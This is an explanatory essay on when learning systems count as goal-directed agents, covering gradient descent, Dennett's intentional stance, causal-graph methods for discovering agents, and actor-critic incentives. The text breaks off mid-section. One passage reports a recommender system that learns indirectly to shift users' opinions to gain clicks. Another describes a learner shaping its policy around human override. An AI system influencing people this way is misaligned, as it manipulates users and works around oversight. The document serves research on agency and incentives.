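# How goal-directed behaviour can arise in learning systems built from parts without goals

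## Learning procedures and the three places an agent might be found

Researchers in machine learning, causal modelling and the philosophy of mind study when a machine whose behaviour comes from training rather than explicit programming, or the process that trains it, pursues a goal. The word "agent" is little help here, because in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, it refers to whatever picks the actions, even if it picks them at random. The question is difficult because training consists of small arithmetical steps, none of which aims at anything. Yet the steps together, or the system they produce, can behave as if some outcome mattered, and can take a new route to that outcome when the old one stops working.

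### What a learning procedure does

A system that learns has *parameters*, numbers that fix how it turns inputs into outputs. A large neural network has billions of them. A *learning procedure* is a rule that repeatedly changes these numbers in response to data, loss or reward. The *loss* is a single number that measures how badly the current parameters fit the data, so lower is better. Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, treats learning as the search for parameters that make the average loss over a set of training examples as small as possible. Most procedures search by *gradient descent*: they compute the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and move the parameter a little way downhill. With θ for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for a small positive number, the learning rate, the whole rule is

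θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Suppose a system multiplies its input by one parameter, w, and has one training example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, it is 16, and its slope with respect to w is −16. Subtracting the slope times a learning rate of 0.01 raises w to 1.16 and the output to 2.32, which reduces the loss to about 13.5. Each further step removes 8 per cent of the remaining error, so w approaches 3, where the output is correct.

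The number 3 appears nowhere in the step, which is a reason to doubt that the procedure is trying to reach it. The number 6 does appear, but only as part of the slope calculation. The step does not compare the loss before and after, or try two values of w to see which does better. With a learning rate of 0.3, the same rule moves w to 5.8, where the loss is about 31. The next step increases the loss again, and the procedure keeps applying the rule anyway. If anyone here prefers a low loss, it is the person who chose a learning rate of 0.01 over 0.3.

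A small enough step of gradient descent lowers the loss wherever the slope is not zero. This describes only one step, and *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) cautions that the behaviour of gradient descent over many steps does not follow from it in any obvious way.

Often the rule cannot use the goal that an engineer would most naturally state. Someone who wants a classifier to make few mistakes might use the number of mistakes as the loss. But as Cho explains, a tiny change to the parameters almost never changes that number, so the loss is flat nearly everywhere and its slope doesn't indicate how to adjust the parameters. Engineers therefore minimise a smoother quantity instead, which already differs from what people want from the system.

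Reinforcement learning trains a system using *reward* instead of a loss on fixed examples. In the usual arrangement, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the system chooses an action, its environment returns an observation, and training searches for a *policy* with a high expected total reward. A policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A common kind of update makes actions more probable when high reward has followed them. Baxter and Bartlett's *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* presents an algorithm of this kind. From a single run of experience, it estimates the gradient of the average reward with respect to the policy's parameters, which an optimiser can then follow to a local maximum. The estimate requires no knowledge of the environment's underlying state, so the procedure can improve a policy at a task without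 having any description of the situation the policy is in.

Training eventually stops and *deployment* begins, when people put the system to use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the full sequence as defining the behaviour, measuring it, training, testing and deploying, with engineers returning to an earlier stage when the system fails in use. In the simplest case, the parameters never change after training, and the system is then a *frozen policy* that receives no reward.

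### Training process, policy or component

The agent could be the training process as a whole, the policy it produces, or a component or group of components inside the system.

The case for treating the training process as an agent is that it would produce a different policy if it were run again in a changed environment. For this reason Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count the process of reinforcement learning as an agent. In general they do not count the policy as one, because after training it will not adjust to a change in what its actions bring about. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it as before, but its designers, had they known, would have built a different thermostat. They therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not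 the thermostat alone. This sounds odd, and they admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

Two of the same researchers had earlier emphasised a different point about frozen policies. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call the utility function of such a policy "a kind of fiction", because nothing rewards the policy any longer. (A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the system is taken to prefer.) They argue that the fiction is still good for prediction, because the policy acts as if it were optimising its training reward. How well it predicts is uncertain, though, since Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not adopt that reward as its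 goal, especially where deployment differs from training. If a frozen policy does have a goal, then, the reward function in the training code is only a first guess at that goal.

The agent is harder still to locate when a learning system has several components. In the *actor-critic* method, a critic learns to predict the reward that each action will bring, and an actor learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highly. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that neither maximises reward, although the pair seems to. They also mention the proposal, which they trace to Thomas Nagel and Marvin Minsky, that a human mind is composed of smaller agents. On that view, no single level is the right one at which to look for an agent.

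The answers can differ because different things can change in each place, and in response to different things. Reward changes the parameters only during training. A frozen policy can respond only to what it observes while it runs, though with a memory it may respond to a good deal. The actor responds to the critic's ratings, and the critic responds to its own errors. A change in the world may therefore affect one of these places but not another. Some of the disagreement also arises because people draw the boundary of "the system" differently, and so may be judging different objects. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from a definition that requires an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its outputs in pursuit of that goal. It then observes that even a thermostat allows several choices of boundary and goal.

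### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to talk about goals that does not require finding one inside the machine. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, the player traces the physical causes through the circuits, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. From the design stance, the player follows the program and assumes that every part does its job, but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The player can still work out which move would be best, given the aims of chess and the position on the board, and expect the computer to make it. This is the *intentional stance*, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In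 *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the steps. The predictor decides to treat the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose, works out what it ought to want in the same way, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett himself raised the problem that the recipe seems to work on everything. A lectern might believe that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to remain there. This predicts that the lectern will stay put, and it does. Dennett replied that the prediction adds nothing, because everybody already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The same problem arises in the mathematics. As Jørgensen and colleagues note, anything counts as a perfect maximiser of a utility function that gives all outcomes the same value,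 so describing something this way is always correct but uninformative.

Dennett's emphasis shifted on whether agency is a fact about the system or a convenience for the observer. In 1971 he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. Ten years later he argued that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that whether it succeeds is perfectly objective. In his example, Martians who could compute every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone would still miss something real if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order for shares. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue instead that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Dennett's argument is strongest for human beings, whose behaviour is so rich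 that rival interpretations rarely fit equally well. But many different goals may exactly predict the behaviour of a small trained policy with only a few possible actions.

The stance has another gap if one applies it only to a system's observed behaviour. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, and a firm that sets its price where profit is greatest. Crediting the rock with a desire to hold back water would predict its behaviour correctly as long as nobody changed the pipe. If someone widened the pipe, the rock would stay as it is and water would run past it. If customers became more sensitive to price and the firm learned of it, the firm would probably change its price. The firm's price depends on what would bring about the outcome, while the rock's size does not, and no amount of watching the two undisturbed would reveal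 this difference.

The condition that the firm learns of the change matters because a firm that has heard nothing will keep its old price even if it is goal-directed. Any fair test of a learning system must also give the system a chance to learn of the change.

The test can also be applied to the one-parameter system from earlier. If the right output for the input 2 changes from 6 to 10, the trained system, frozen with w at 3, still outputs 6, but the learning procedure, run again on the new example, settles at w = 5. On this comparison the trained system resembles the rock and the learning procedure resembles the firm, although the procedure is only the subtraction above. The test may well seem too easy to pass, since a marble in a bowl also comes to rest somewhere else when someone tilts the bowl.

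### Causal graphs, interventions and hidden states

To make "depends on" precise, most of the formal work uses *causal graphs*. A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. In an example from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, Mr Jones decides whether to turn on his sprinkler, and an arrow runs from that decision to the greenness of his grass. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the way it depends on its causes, such as how the grass responds to water or what rule Mr Jones follows in watering it. The graph can also include points for these mechanisms, called *mechanism variables*. It can then show that his watering rule depends on what kind of grass he has, which the plain graph leaves out.

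An *intervention* replaces the usual mechanism of a variable and leaves the other mechanisms alone. In Levine's example, seeing smoke makes fire more likely but making smoke with a smoke machine does not, so intervening can separate cause from correlation where observing cannot. For learning systems, timing also matters. Mr Jones has no chance to change his habits if somebody soaks his lawn once without telling him, but if somebody replants it with grass that needs less water, he can find out and water less. A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change like the replanting, made so that the learner can adjust to it.

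Many learning systems must also act without seeing everything that matters. The standard model of this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. At each step, the system receives an observation that carries partial and perhaps noisy information about the world's hidden state, and it chooses an action. The next state depends on the present state, the action and chance. For example, a robot in a building with identical corridors cannot tell where it is from one camera image, but it may be able to if it also uses the turns it has taken. A policy in a POMDP can therefore depend on the whole history of observations and actions, and π(a | h) is the probability of taking action a after history h. When every observation reveals the full state, the model reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

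The running example is a mouse. Dennett used one in 1971 to point out that if a mouse sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, everyone knows which way it will go, without studying mice in mazes. *Discovering when an agent is present in a system* (2022), a short account by Kenton and colleagues of their work, puts a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, with cheese sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The mouse sets off left or right, but the floor is icy and it may end up on the opposite side. In the causal graph, the mouse's choice influences its position, which influences whether it gets the cheese. An experimenter can change where the cheese usually lies or how the ice moves the mouse. Suppose the ice now carries the mouse the wrong way more often than not, and the mouse has had time to learn this. If its behaviour depends on getting the cheese, it will set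 off away from the cheese, whereas a mouse with a mere habit of running towards cheese will keep doing so and mostly miss.

### More than convergence

Saying that a process converges describes where it ends up. Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, does the same. It covers any part of the world that reliably moves toward one of a few target states. The marble meets this definition, and so does gradient descent with a sensible learning rate. Kenton and colleagues object that the definition doesn't specify which part of such a system is the agent and which is its environment.

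A system is *goal-adaptive* if it changes its policy when its actions come to affect the goal differently, so that it still pursues the goal. Anyone who says that a learning system contains a goal-adaptive agent has to name the part and the goal, and predict how that part would behave in circumstances that have not yet occurred. Researchers have turned that prediction into a formal criterion, and others have tried to measure how well a goal accounts for behaviour. Either way, the prediction must be able to fail, as it does for the rock. The test for a training process, a policy or a component is therefore whether its behaviour would shift as the goal requires if its actions began to affect the supposed goal differently and it had the chance to register the change.

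## The adaptation test: would the policy change if actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues turn the adaptation test into a procedure that formally defines an agent. A researcher intervenes on a system, draws a causal graph from the results, and uses the graph to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. The researcher doesn't need to know beforehand who is deciding or what they want, and may find no agent.

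### Mechanised causal models

The procedure uses a causal model with two layers. The lower layer is an ordinary *structural causal model*, in which each variable is set by an equation from its causes and random noise. Its variables are called *object-level* variables. For the mouse on the ice, they are the direction it sets off in (D), the square it ends up in (X) and whether it gets the cheese (U). The arrows run from D to X to U.

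The upper layer consists of one mechanism variable for each object-level variable. The mechanism of X is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism of U is where the cheese usually lies, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. Unlike the lower layer, the upper layer may contain loops, because two players in a game can each adjust their rule to the other's.

Researchers usually assume that one mechanism does not respond to another, so most causal models have no arrows between mechanisms. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way however mountainous a country is. Agents break this assumption because an agent's rule depends on what its actions will lead to. The procedure therefore looks for evidence such as an arrow from the ice to the mouse's rule.

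An intervention can act on either the mechanism layer or the object layer. The distinction comes from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), which separates interventions made before the players choose their policies from those made afterwards. Kenton and colleagues explain it with repeated trials. Suppose the mouse goes through the same three squares many times and can adjust its rule using only earlier trials. A mechanism intervention applies in every trial. An object-level intervention changes a variable in a single trial after the mouse's learning has settled, like soaking Mr Jones's lawn once without telling him.

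Real systems may fall between these cases, with some parts informed of a change and others not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to games in which each agent bases its decisions only on the interventions it can see.

### From interventions to decisions and goals

The researcher finds all the arrows in the graph by testing every ordered pair of variables. For each pair, the researcher fixes all the other variables by intervention and varies the first. If the distribution of the second changes under at least one setting of the other variables, an arrow runs from the first to the second.

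This takes a lot of work, even for the mouse model, whose six variables make 30 ordered pairs. If each variable had two values, each pair may need checking against 16 settings of the other four, and every check on the mouse's rule requires a new round of learning. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient methods exist. Even so, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom helped devise the procedure, consider it theoretical rather than usable in practice.

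An arrow into the mouse's rule is not enough to show what the mouse is after. The rule responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, and the mouse presumably has no interest in ice. Two mechanisms might also be linked for reasons that have nothing to do with a goal. The researcher therefore looks for *terminal edges*. An arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V is terminal if it meets both of these conditions:

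- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism when nothing further along responds to W. This shows that W matters in itself, and not only as a means to something else.
- V's mechanism stops responding to W's mechanism when nothing further along responds to V. This shows that V's mechanism was responding because of what V brings about.

The researcher cuts a variable off from its effects by intervening on the mechanism of each variable it directly affects, so that those variables no longer depend on their object-level causes. The intervention has to be on the mechanisms so that an agent, if there is one, can learn that the connection is gone.

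A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities. If no mechanism responds to any other, as in a chain where X causes Y and Y causes Z, the result is an ordinary causal graph with no agents.

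### The mouse, worked through

Kenton and colleagues suppose that the mouse ends up in the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. A mouse that sets off to the right gets the cheese if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead:

P(cheese if it goes right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

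Going left succeeds the other 30 per cent of the time. The sum equals ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½), so going right is better exactly when p and q are both above or both below one half.

| Chance of landing where it aimed (p) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (q) | Going right succeeds | Going left succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
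| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

If the experimenter moves the cheese so that q falls to 0.1, a mouse that relearns from new trials switches to the left and still succeeds 70 per cent of the time. A mouse with a frozen rule keeps going right, and its success rate falls to 30 per cent. An arrow therefore runs from the cheese's usual place to the learning mouse's rule, but not to the frozen rule.

An experiment could miss this. If q falls only to 0.6, going right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so even a mouse that learns perfectly has no reason to switch. If the experimenter moves the cheese and reverses the ice together, as in the last row, going right is again the best choice, and an adaptable mouse appears to act from habit. The procedure therefore varies one thing at a time and tries many settings of the rest.

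The next step is to find out which arrows are terminal. Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it ends up. The mouse's position no longer affects whether it eats, so its rule stops responding to the ice. The arrow from the ice to the rule is not terminal, and the mouse's position is only a means. The cheese affects nothing further along in the model, so there is no effect to cut off. If the experimenter then makes the ice so slippery that the mouse's final square doesn't depend on the direction it chose, neither direction is better, and the rule stops responding to where the cheese lies. The arrow from the cheese to the rule is therefore terminal. Setting off left or right is a decision, and getting the cheese is its utility.

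To pass the test, the mouse must change its rule, and a change in its movements or success rate is not enough. In the version of the example that MacDermott and colleagues use, the mouse observes where the cheese is. On the same ice, such a mouse with a frozen rule of setting off towards the cheese succeeds 75 per cent of the time wherever the cheese usually lies, because the rule takes the cheese's position as an input. But if the ice reverses and p falls to 0.25, the frozen mouse succeeds only 25 per cent of the time, while a mouse that can learn sets off away from the cheese and still succeeds 75 per cent of the time. A frozen policy can therefore look adaptable because it has the right inputs, so the test has to use changes that those inputs don't reveal. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure relies on behaviour under ordinary conditions, but they suggest that interventions of this kind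 may separate true goals from spurious ones that predict the same behaviour.

### What the correctness theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure works for any system that is in fact a game and that meets five assumptions. It then returns exactly the right graph, with every arrow, decision, utility and agent correctly identified. In plain words, the assumptions are these:

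- Each agent's decisions affect its own utilities, and the links between them form a single connected group that contains no other agent's decisions or utilities.
- Whatever the intervention, every agent does the best it can for its own utility, given what the other agents do, in every situation it could face.
- An agent with two equally good rules always chooses between them by the same fixed order, so it never switches for no reason.
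- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges coming in.
- An intervention on a variable's mechanism can make the variable depend on its causes in any way at all.

Few training procedures meet the requirement to do the best possible in every situation. The procedure for identifying decisions can still work under weaker conditions. The model must include the utility, or something on the path from the decision to the utility, and it must matter enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some available intervention must change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to that intervention. Under these conditions, however, the procedure may also label something as a decision when it is not one.

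The proof rules out false positives by assuming that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. The theorem is therefore not evidence that an adaptive system really is an agent. It shows that in a game with ideal players, experiments can identify those players. For an unfamiliar system, nobody knows in advance whether the assumption holds. In that case, the definition simply equates agency with adapting to consequences, and we can judge it only by the cases it includes and excludes.

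### Training processes, frozen policies and thermostats

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the mechanism that determines the action, and the environment supplies the mechanisms that determine the next state and the reward. When researchers change the environment, they find a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the policy only if they also rerun the training. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the training process as an agent. They say a learned policy is not an agent "in general", which leaves room for policies that can detect a change and adjust while running.

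The same robot can pass or fail this test, depending on what the researcher allows to happen between changing the effects of its actions and measuring its policy. Under this test, the agent is the robot together with a procedure that could have produced a different robot.

The same scheme applies to the thermostat with the altered heater. Altering the heater changes the mechanism that determines the room's temperature, but the rule of a thermostat already on the wall does not change in response, so there is no arrow from the mechanism to the rule. An arrow appears only if the experiment includes the designers, and the goal is then a certain room temperature.

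In one respect, though, the training process is more interesting than the thermostat, because nobody has to rethink the policy when training runs in a new environment. The thermostat's adaptation comes entirely from its designers, who were already agents and wanted a warm room. In training, the same arithmetic that produced the old policy produces the new one, and although people chose the reward, no step of the arithmetic aims at it. The evidence is also better, because anyone with the code can rerun the training, whereas we can only guess what the thermostat's designers would have done.

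Which verdict to use depends on what somebody wants to predict. Treating the system as a fixed rule is appropriate for predicting how it will behave if something changes after it is installed. An engineer predicting the result of the next training run should instead treat the process as pursuing its reward, and the arrows indicate what it will take into account. In one example that Kenton and colleagues analyse, a human can override the learner's actions. The learned rule depends on how the overriding works, because a learner that ignored it would generally do worse. Changing how people override the system and retraining it should therefore produce a different policy.

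### How learning enters the definition

The terminal edge in the mouse's graph seems to point backwards in time, from the cheese, which comes last, to the rule behind the choice, which comes first. Kenton and colleagues show where such an arrow comes from using a *bandit* algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward each time.

They first draw two rounds separately. The rule in the second round depends on which arm the algorithm chose in the first round and what reward it received, and that reward depended on the odds of a payout. All of these effects run forward in time. They then remove the first round's choice and reward from the graph, which leaves a direct arrow from the payout odds in the first round to the rule in the second. Finally, they merge each mechanism in the first round with its counterpart in the second. Intervening on a merged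 mechanism means setting it in both rounds, while observing it means looking at it in the second round only. This produces a graph of a single round, with a terminal edge from the payout odds to the rule for choosing an arm. The choice of arm is a decision and the reward is its utility.

The backward arrow is shorthand for an ordinary process in which earlier results change later choices. The definition includes learning, because mechanism interventions last across trials and researchers record the rule only once it has settled. A system cannot pass the test if it receives no feedback between trials and no other information about the change.

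The bandit example also suggests a reply to the most damaging objection that MacDermott and colleagues raise against the definition. They object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, so essentially the same mouse model can be written with or without mechanism variables. The procedure finds an agent only in the version with mechanism variables, although both versions describe the same mouse. In a process that repeats, however, the distinction is not arbitrary, because object-level variables describe what happens within a round and mechanism variables describe what governs all the rounds. This reply is weaker for a system that has no clear rounds or that revises its policy halfway through a task.

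Reading off the rule after it has settled also assumes that it settles. Strictly, the researcher would need to observe infinitely many trials. The one-parameter system never settles if its learning rate is 0.3, so it has no final rule to read off. Jørgensen and colleagues note that models of this kind describe equilibria and are not naturally suited to analysing the learning that leads to them. When several learners adjust to one another, their policies can cycle indefinitely.

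The definition gives only a yes or a no, but engineers usually stop training well before strict convergence, so somebody must decide how much adaptation is enough. In the essay with Mr Jones and his sprinkler, MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring how quickly a system adapts to an intervention and how well it performs with the intervention compared with without it. These measures would distinguish a slow or clumsy learner from a system that does not learn at all.

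### Does a regression fit count?

A *regression* fits a rule that predicts a number from data, and it gives a different rule when the data change. The one-parameter system is a very small regression, and few people would call it an agent. Under the formal definition, whether it counts as one depends on why the fit changes.

Suppose the right output for the input 2 is sometimes 4 and sometimes 8, equally often. With squared error as the loss, gradient descent settles at w = 3, which gives an output of 6. If the engineer changes the loss to weight squared error nine times as heavily for overestimates as for underestimates, w falls to 2.2 and the output to 4.4. The fitted rule therefore responds to the mechanism of the loss, and the loss affects nothing downstream. If the loss stopped depending on the output, its slope would be zero and w would not change. The edge from the loss to the fitted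 rule is terminal, so the output is a decision and a low loss is its goal. By this test, a regression that learns by gradient descent is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also classify the critic in an actor-critic system, which minimises the squared error of its predictions, as an agent.

But the least-squares fit can also be calculated with a formula. With x for the inputs and y for the right outputs, w = Σxy / Σx², which gives 3 directly from the same data. If the loss is calculated only afterwards, as a score, then penalising overestimates nine times as heavily changes the score but leaves w at 3. The fit responds to the data, but it would still do so if its outputs affected nothing. No terminal edge leads into it, and its output is not a decision.

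Kenton and colleagues describe a component much like this in a recommendation system. The system chooses content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. An earlier proposal had recommended this arrangement to remove any incentive to shift people's opinions. But if engineers fit the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to content changes the predictions. Their analysis classifies the predicted clicks as the system's utility rather than a decision, even though the mechanism behind them adapts. The recommender's policy then adapts to the new predictions. It therefore adapts indirectly to how its content changes people, which the arrangement was meant to prevent.

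So the test can classify two fits differently even when they produce the same line from the same data. This makes some sense, because the gradient-descent fit responds to how its errors are penalised and the formula does not. But a statistician who would choose another formula if the penalties changed would restore the arrow, just as the designers do for the thermostat. The difference disappears in the version of the theory by Jørgensen and colleagues, who treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph and not as a variable that someone can intervene on. For them, a part of the model is a *non-trivial agent* if it does the best it can for some utility in all circumstances and behaves differently in at least two of them. Given enough data, the least-squares formula meets this description, with negative squared error as its utility, so both fits count as agents.

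The marble in a bowl is a harder case. We can treat the marble's resting place and its height as two variables, with the shape of the bowl determining how height depends on place. If someone reshapes the bowl, the marble settles somewhere else. If someone puts it on a flat table, where every place has the same height, it stays wherever they leave it. By the same steps that applied to the regression, the resting place is a decision and being low is its goal. Two possible objections to this conclusion also apply to the regression. The marble's place does not cause its height in the way that the mouse's move causes it to get the cheese, but a computer calculates the loss from the output in much the same way as height follows from place. A dent high on the side of the bowl would trap the marble above the lowest point, but gradient descent can also get stuck. The assumption that only decisions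 adapt to their consequences does exclude the marble, but that assumption comes from the modeller and not from any experiment.

It seems better to accept the regression as an agent in this thin sense than to add a requirement that excludes it. Richard Ngo's account of goal-directed systems, which Kenton and colleagues mention, includes self-awareness and planning among its conditions. These would exclude the regression, but also most reinforcement learning processes, which neither plan nor know anything about themselves, and whose adaptation is what needs explaining. If we accept the regression, calling a system trained by minimising a loss an "agent" conveys little about it, because nearly every such training process will qualify. It is still informative to specify which variable is the utility and which variables lie between it and the system's outputs. For example, a regression fitted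 to past house prices can lower its loss only by changing its outputs, since the recorded prices are fixed, whereas a system that sets prices and learns from profit reaches its goal through customers' behaviour.

### Shared goals and goals out of reach

The procedure fails in some cases even when every player is an ideal agent. One is the *assistance game*, in which a human and a robot each make two decisions and have the same utility. The human knows their own preferences, but the robot can only watch what the human does. Kenton and colleagues believe that the experiments still produce the right arrows, but the procedure then makes a mistake when it sorts the decisions into agents. Every decision has a terminal edge from the same utility, so the procedure groups all four together and identifies the human and the robot as a single agent.

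Whether two players are treated as one agent or two can matter even if their goals are identical, as an example from Jørgensen and colleagues shows. Each player chooses 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if they both choose 0, both receive 2 if they both choose 1, and they receive nothing if their choices differ. A single agent in control of both choices would pick 1 and 1. Two separate agents could do the same, but they could also get stuck at 0 and 0, because neither gains by switching alone. If each assumes that the other will respond in the best way, they reach 1 and 1, and treating them as one agent gives correct predictions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method might separate agents with a shared utility by checking whether the rules in a group depend on one another in a loop. The rules of a single agent with a good enough memory would not form such a loop.

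The procedure can also miss an agent when no path in the lower layer of the graph leads from the agent's decision to its utility. For example, a father might decide each evening whether to be free to help with homework, while his daughter decides whether to study without knowing what he chose. She finds studying worthwhile only if he is there to help, and he cares only that she studies. His choice on a particular evening doesn't affect whether she studies that evening, but over many evenings she learns what to expect of him and adjusts her own rule. The path to his goal therefore runs from his rule to her rule, and then to what she does.

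In a graph of this shape, the procedure labels the daughter's choice as a decision but the father's choice and his goal as matters of chance. When the researcher tests whether the father's rule responds to anything, they hold the daughter's rule fixed, which blocks the only path through which he has any influence. The theorem's assumptions also exclude agents who plan to use such a path. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses the same kind of graph to distinguish theories of rational choice that disagree about how far people should consider what a choice suggests about them, to themselves and to others. Kenton and colleagues leave open which learners come to influence their utility in this way. A learner that did so would be pursuing its goal, but the finished graph would not show it as an agent.

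## When parts that ignore reward form a system that seeks it

The finished graph in the homework example leaves out an agent, but the graph of an actor-critic system can show every agent correctly and still leave out the goal the whole system seems to pursue. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents in such a system, the actor and the critic, and neither has reward as its utility. Yet engineers build these systems to collect reward, and the systems do collect it.

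### Two learners and a list of scores

Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) analysed actor-critic algorithms in which the critic learns by *temporal differences*, correcting each prediction using the reward and the prediction that follow. Suppose the critic predicts a total future reward of 0.5. The actor acts, a reward of 0.2 arrives, and the critic predicts a further 0.6 from the new situation. The new total is 0.8, so the first prediction was 0.3 too low. The critic raises it, and the actor becomes more likely to repeat the action. The actor learns more slowly than the critic, so the critic can adjust its predictions as the actor's behaviour changes.

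Kenton and colleagues simplify this to a task with one step. The actor chooses an action A, which leads to a state S, which determines the reward R. The critic supplies Q, a list with one predicted reward, or score, for each action. The score of the chosen action is Y = Q(A), and the two parts have these utilities:

actor: Y = Q(A)

critic: W = −(R − Y)²

The actor's utility does not include the reward, and the critic's utility includes it only as a number to predict. A critic that correctly predicts a reward of 0.2 does as well as one that correctly predicts 0.8, so a higher reward does not raise the critic's utility.

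Suppose that going left yields 0.2 and going right yields 0.8. The critic learns these two numbers and the actor goes right. Then someone swaps the rewards. If the actor tries both actions equally often while the critic relearns, and each trial removes 20 per cent of the error in one score, the scores change as follows:

| Trials of each action since the swap | Score for left | Score for right | Action with the higher score |
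|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | right |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | right |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | right |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.51 | right |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | left |

After four trials of each action, the actor prefers the action that now yields more reward. If the experimenter holds the critic fixed instead, the scores stay at 0.2 and 0.8, and the actor keeps preferring right indefinitely, though it now yields only 0.2. If the experimenter left the rewards alone and swapped the scores by hand, the actor would switch to the worse action. The world affects the actor's rule only through the critic. Kenton and colleagues' procedure therefore gives an arrow from the mechanism of the state to the critic's rule, but not to the actor's rule.

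The actor also has to try left now and then. If it always took the action with the higher score, the critic would receive rewards only from going right. The score for right would fall from 0.8 towards 0.2 but never below the old score for left, also 0.2, so the system would never learn that left now yields 0.8.

### A diagram with one agent missing

The actor-critic system posed a problem for an established way of analysing what a system has an incentive to influence. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a causal graph with one decision variable and one or more utility variables. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its decision could change its expected utility through that variable alone. The paper proves that such a graph allows this incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility.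 In one example, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts change a user's opinions, and the opinions affect what the user clicks on. Opinions lie on the path from posts to clicks, so a system that maximises clicks may learn to change them.

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned this kind of analysis in a private communication, which Kenton and colleagues report. In practice the system systematically influences both the state and the reward, but the analysis can miss this. The actor does whatever the scores recommend, so it seems reasonable to treat it as part of the critic's environment and to draw the critic as the only agent. The critic's decision is then its list of scores, and its utility is their accuracy. The path from the scores to their accuracy runs through the score of the chosen action but not through the state or the reward, so by the path criterion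 the system is not trying to influence either of them. A robot trained in this way to push boxes ends up pushing boxes, and an engineer who trusted the diagram would be wrong about what the robot will do to get its reward.

Drawing the actor as a second agent corrects the diagram, but the criterion applies only to graphs with one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues note that if it were applied to the two-agent graph anyway, neither part would have an incentive to influence the state, because the state does not lie between the actor's choice and its score, or between the critic's scores and their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a new concept for several agents would have to capture the influence that the two exert together. They also drew a coarser diagram, in which a single agent chooses the action and has the reward as its utility, and the state lies on the path from the action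 to the reward. They described this diagram as accurate but less detailed, but did not show why anyone should accept it.

### What makes a coarser model correct

A simple model of a system is a *causal abstraction* of a more detailed model if the two give matching predictions when someone intervenes on the system. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives the example of 99 people voting on a proposition after a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for each voter. The simple model divides the voters into three groups of 33 and records only each group's vote total and which side won. Within each group, all the voters respond to the advertising in the same way.

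The coarse model is correct if two ways of calculating the effect of each permitted intervention always give the same probabilities. For the first advertisement, one way is to work out its effect on all 99 voters and then add up their votes, and the other is to run the advertisement in the coarse model and read off the group totals. Forcing the third voter to vote in favour is not permitted, because it isn't clear what this would correspond to in a model that has no individual voters.

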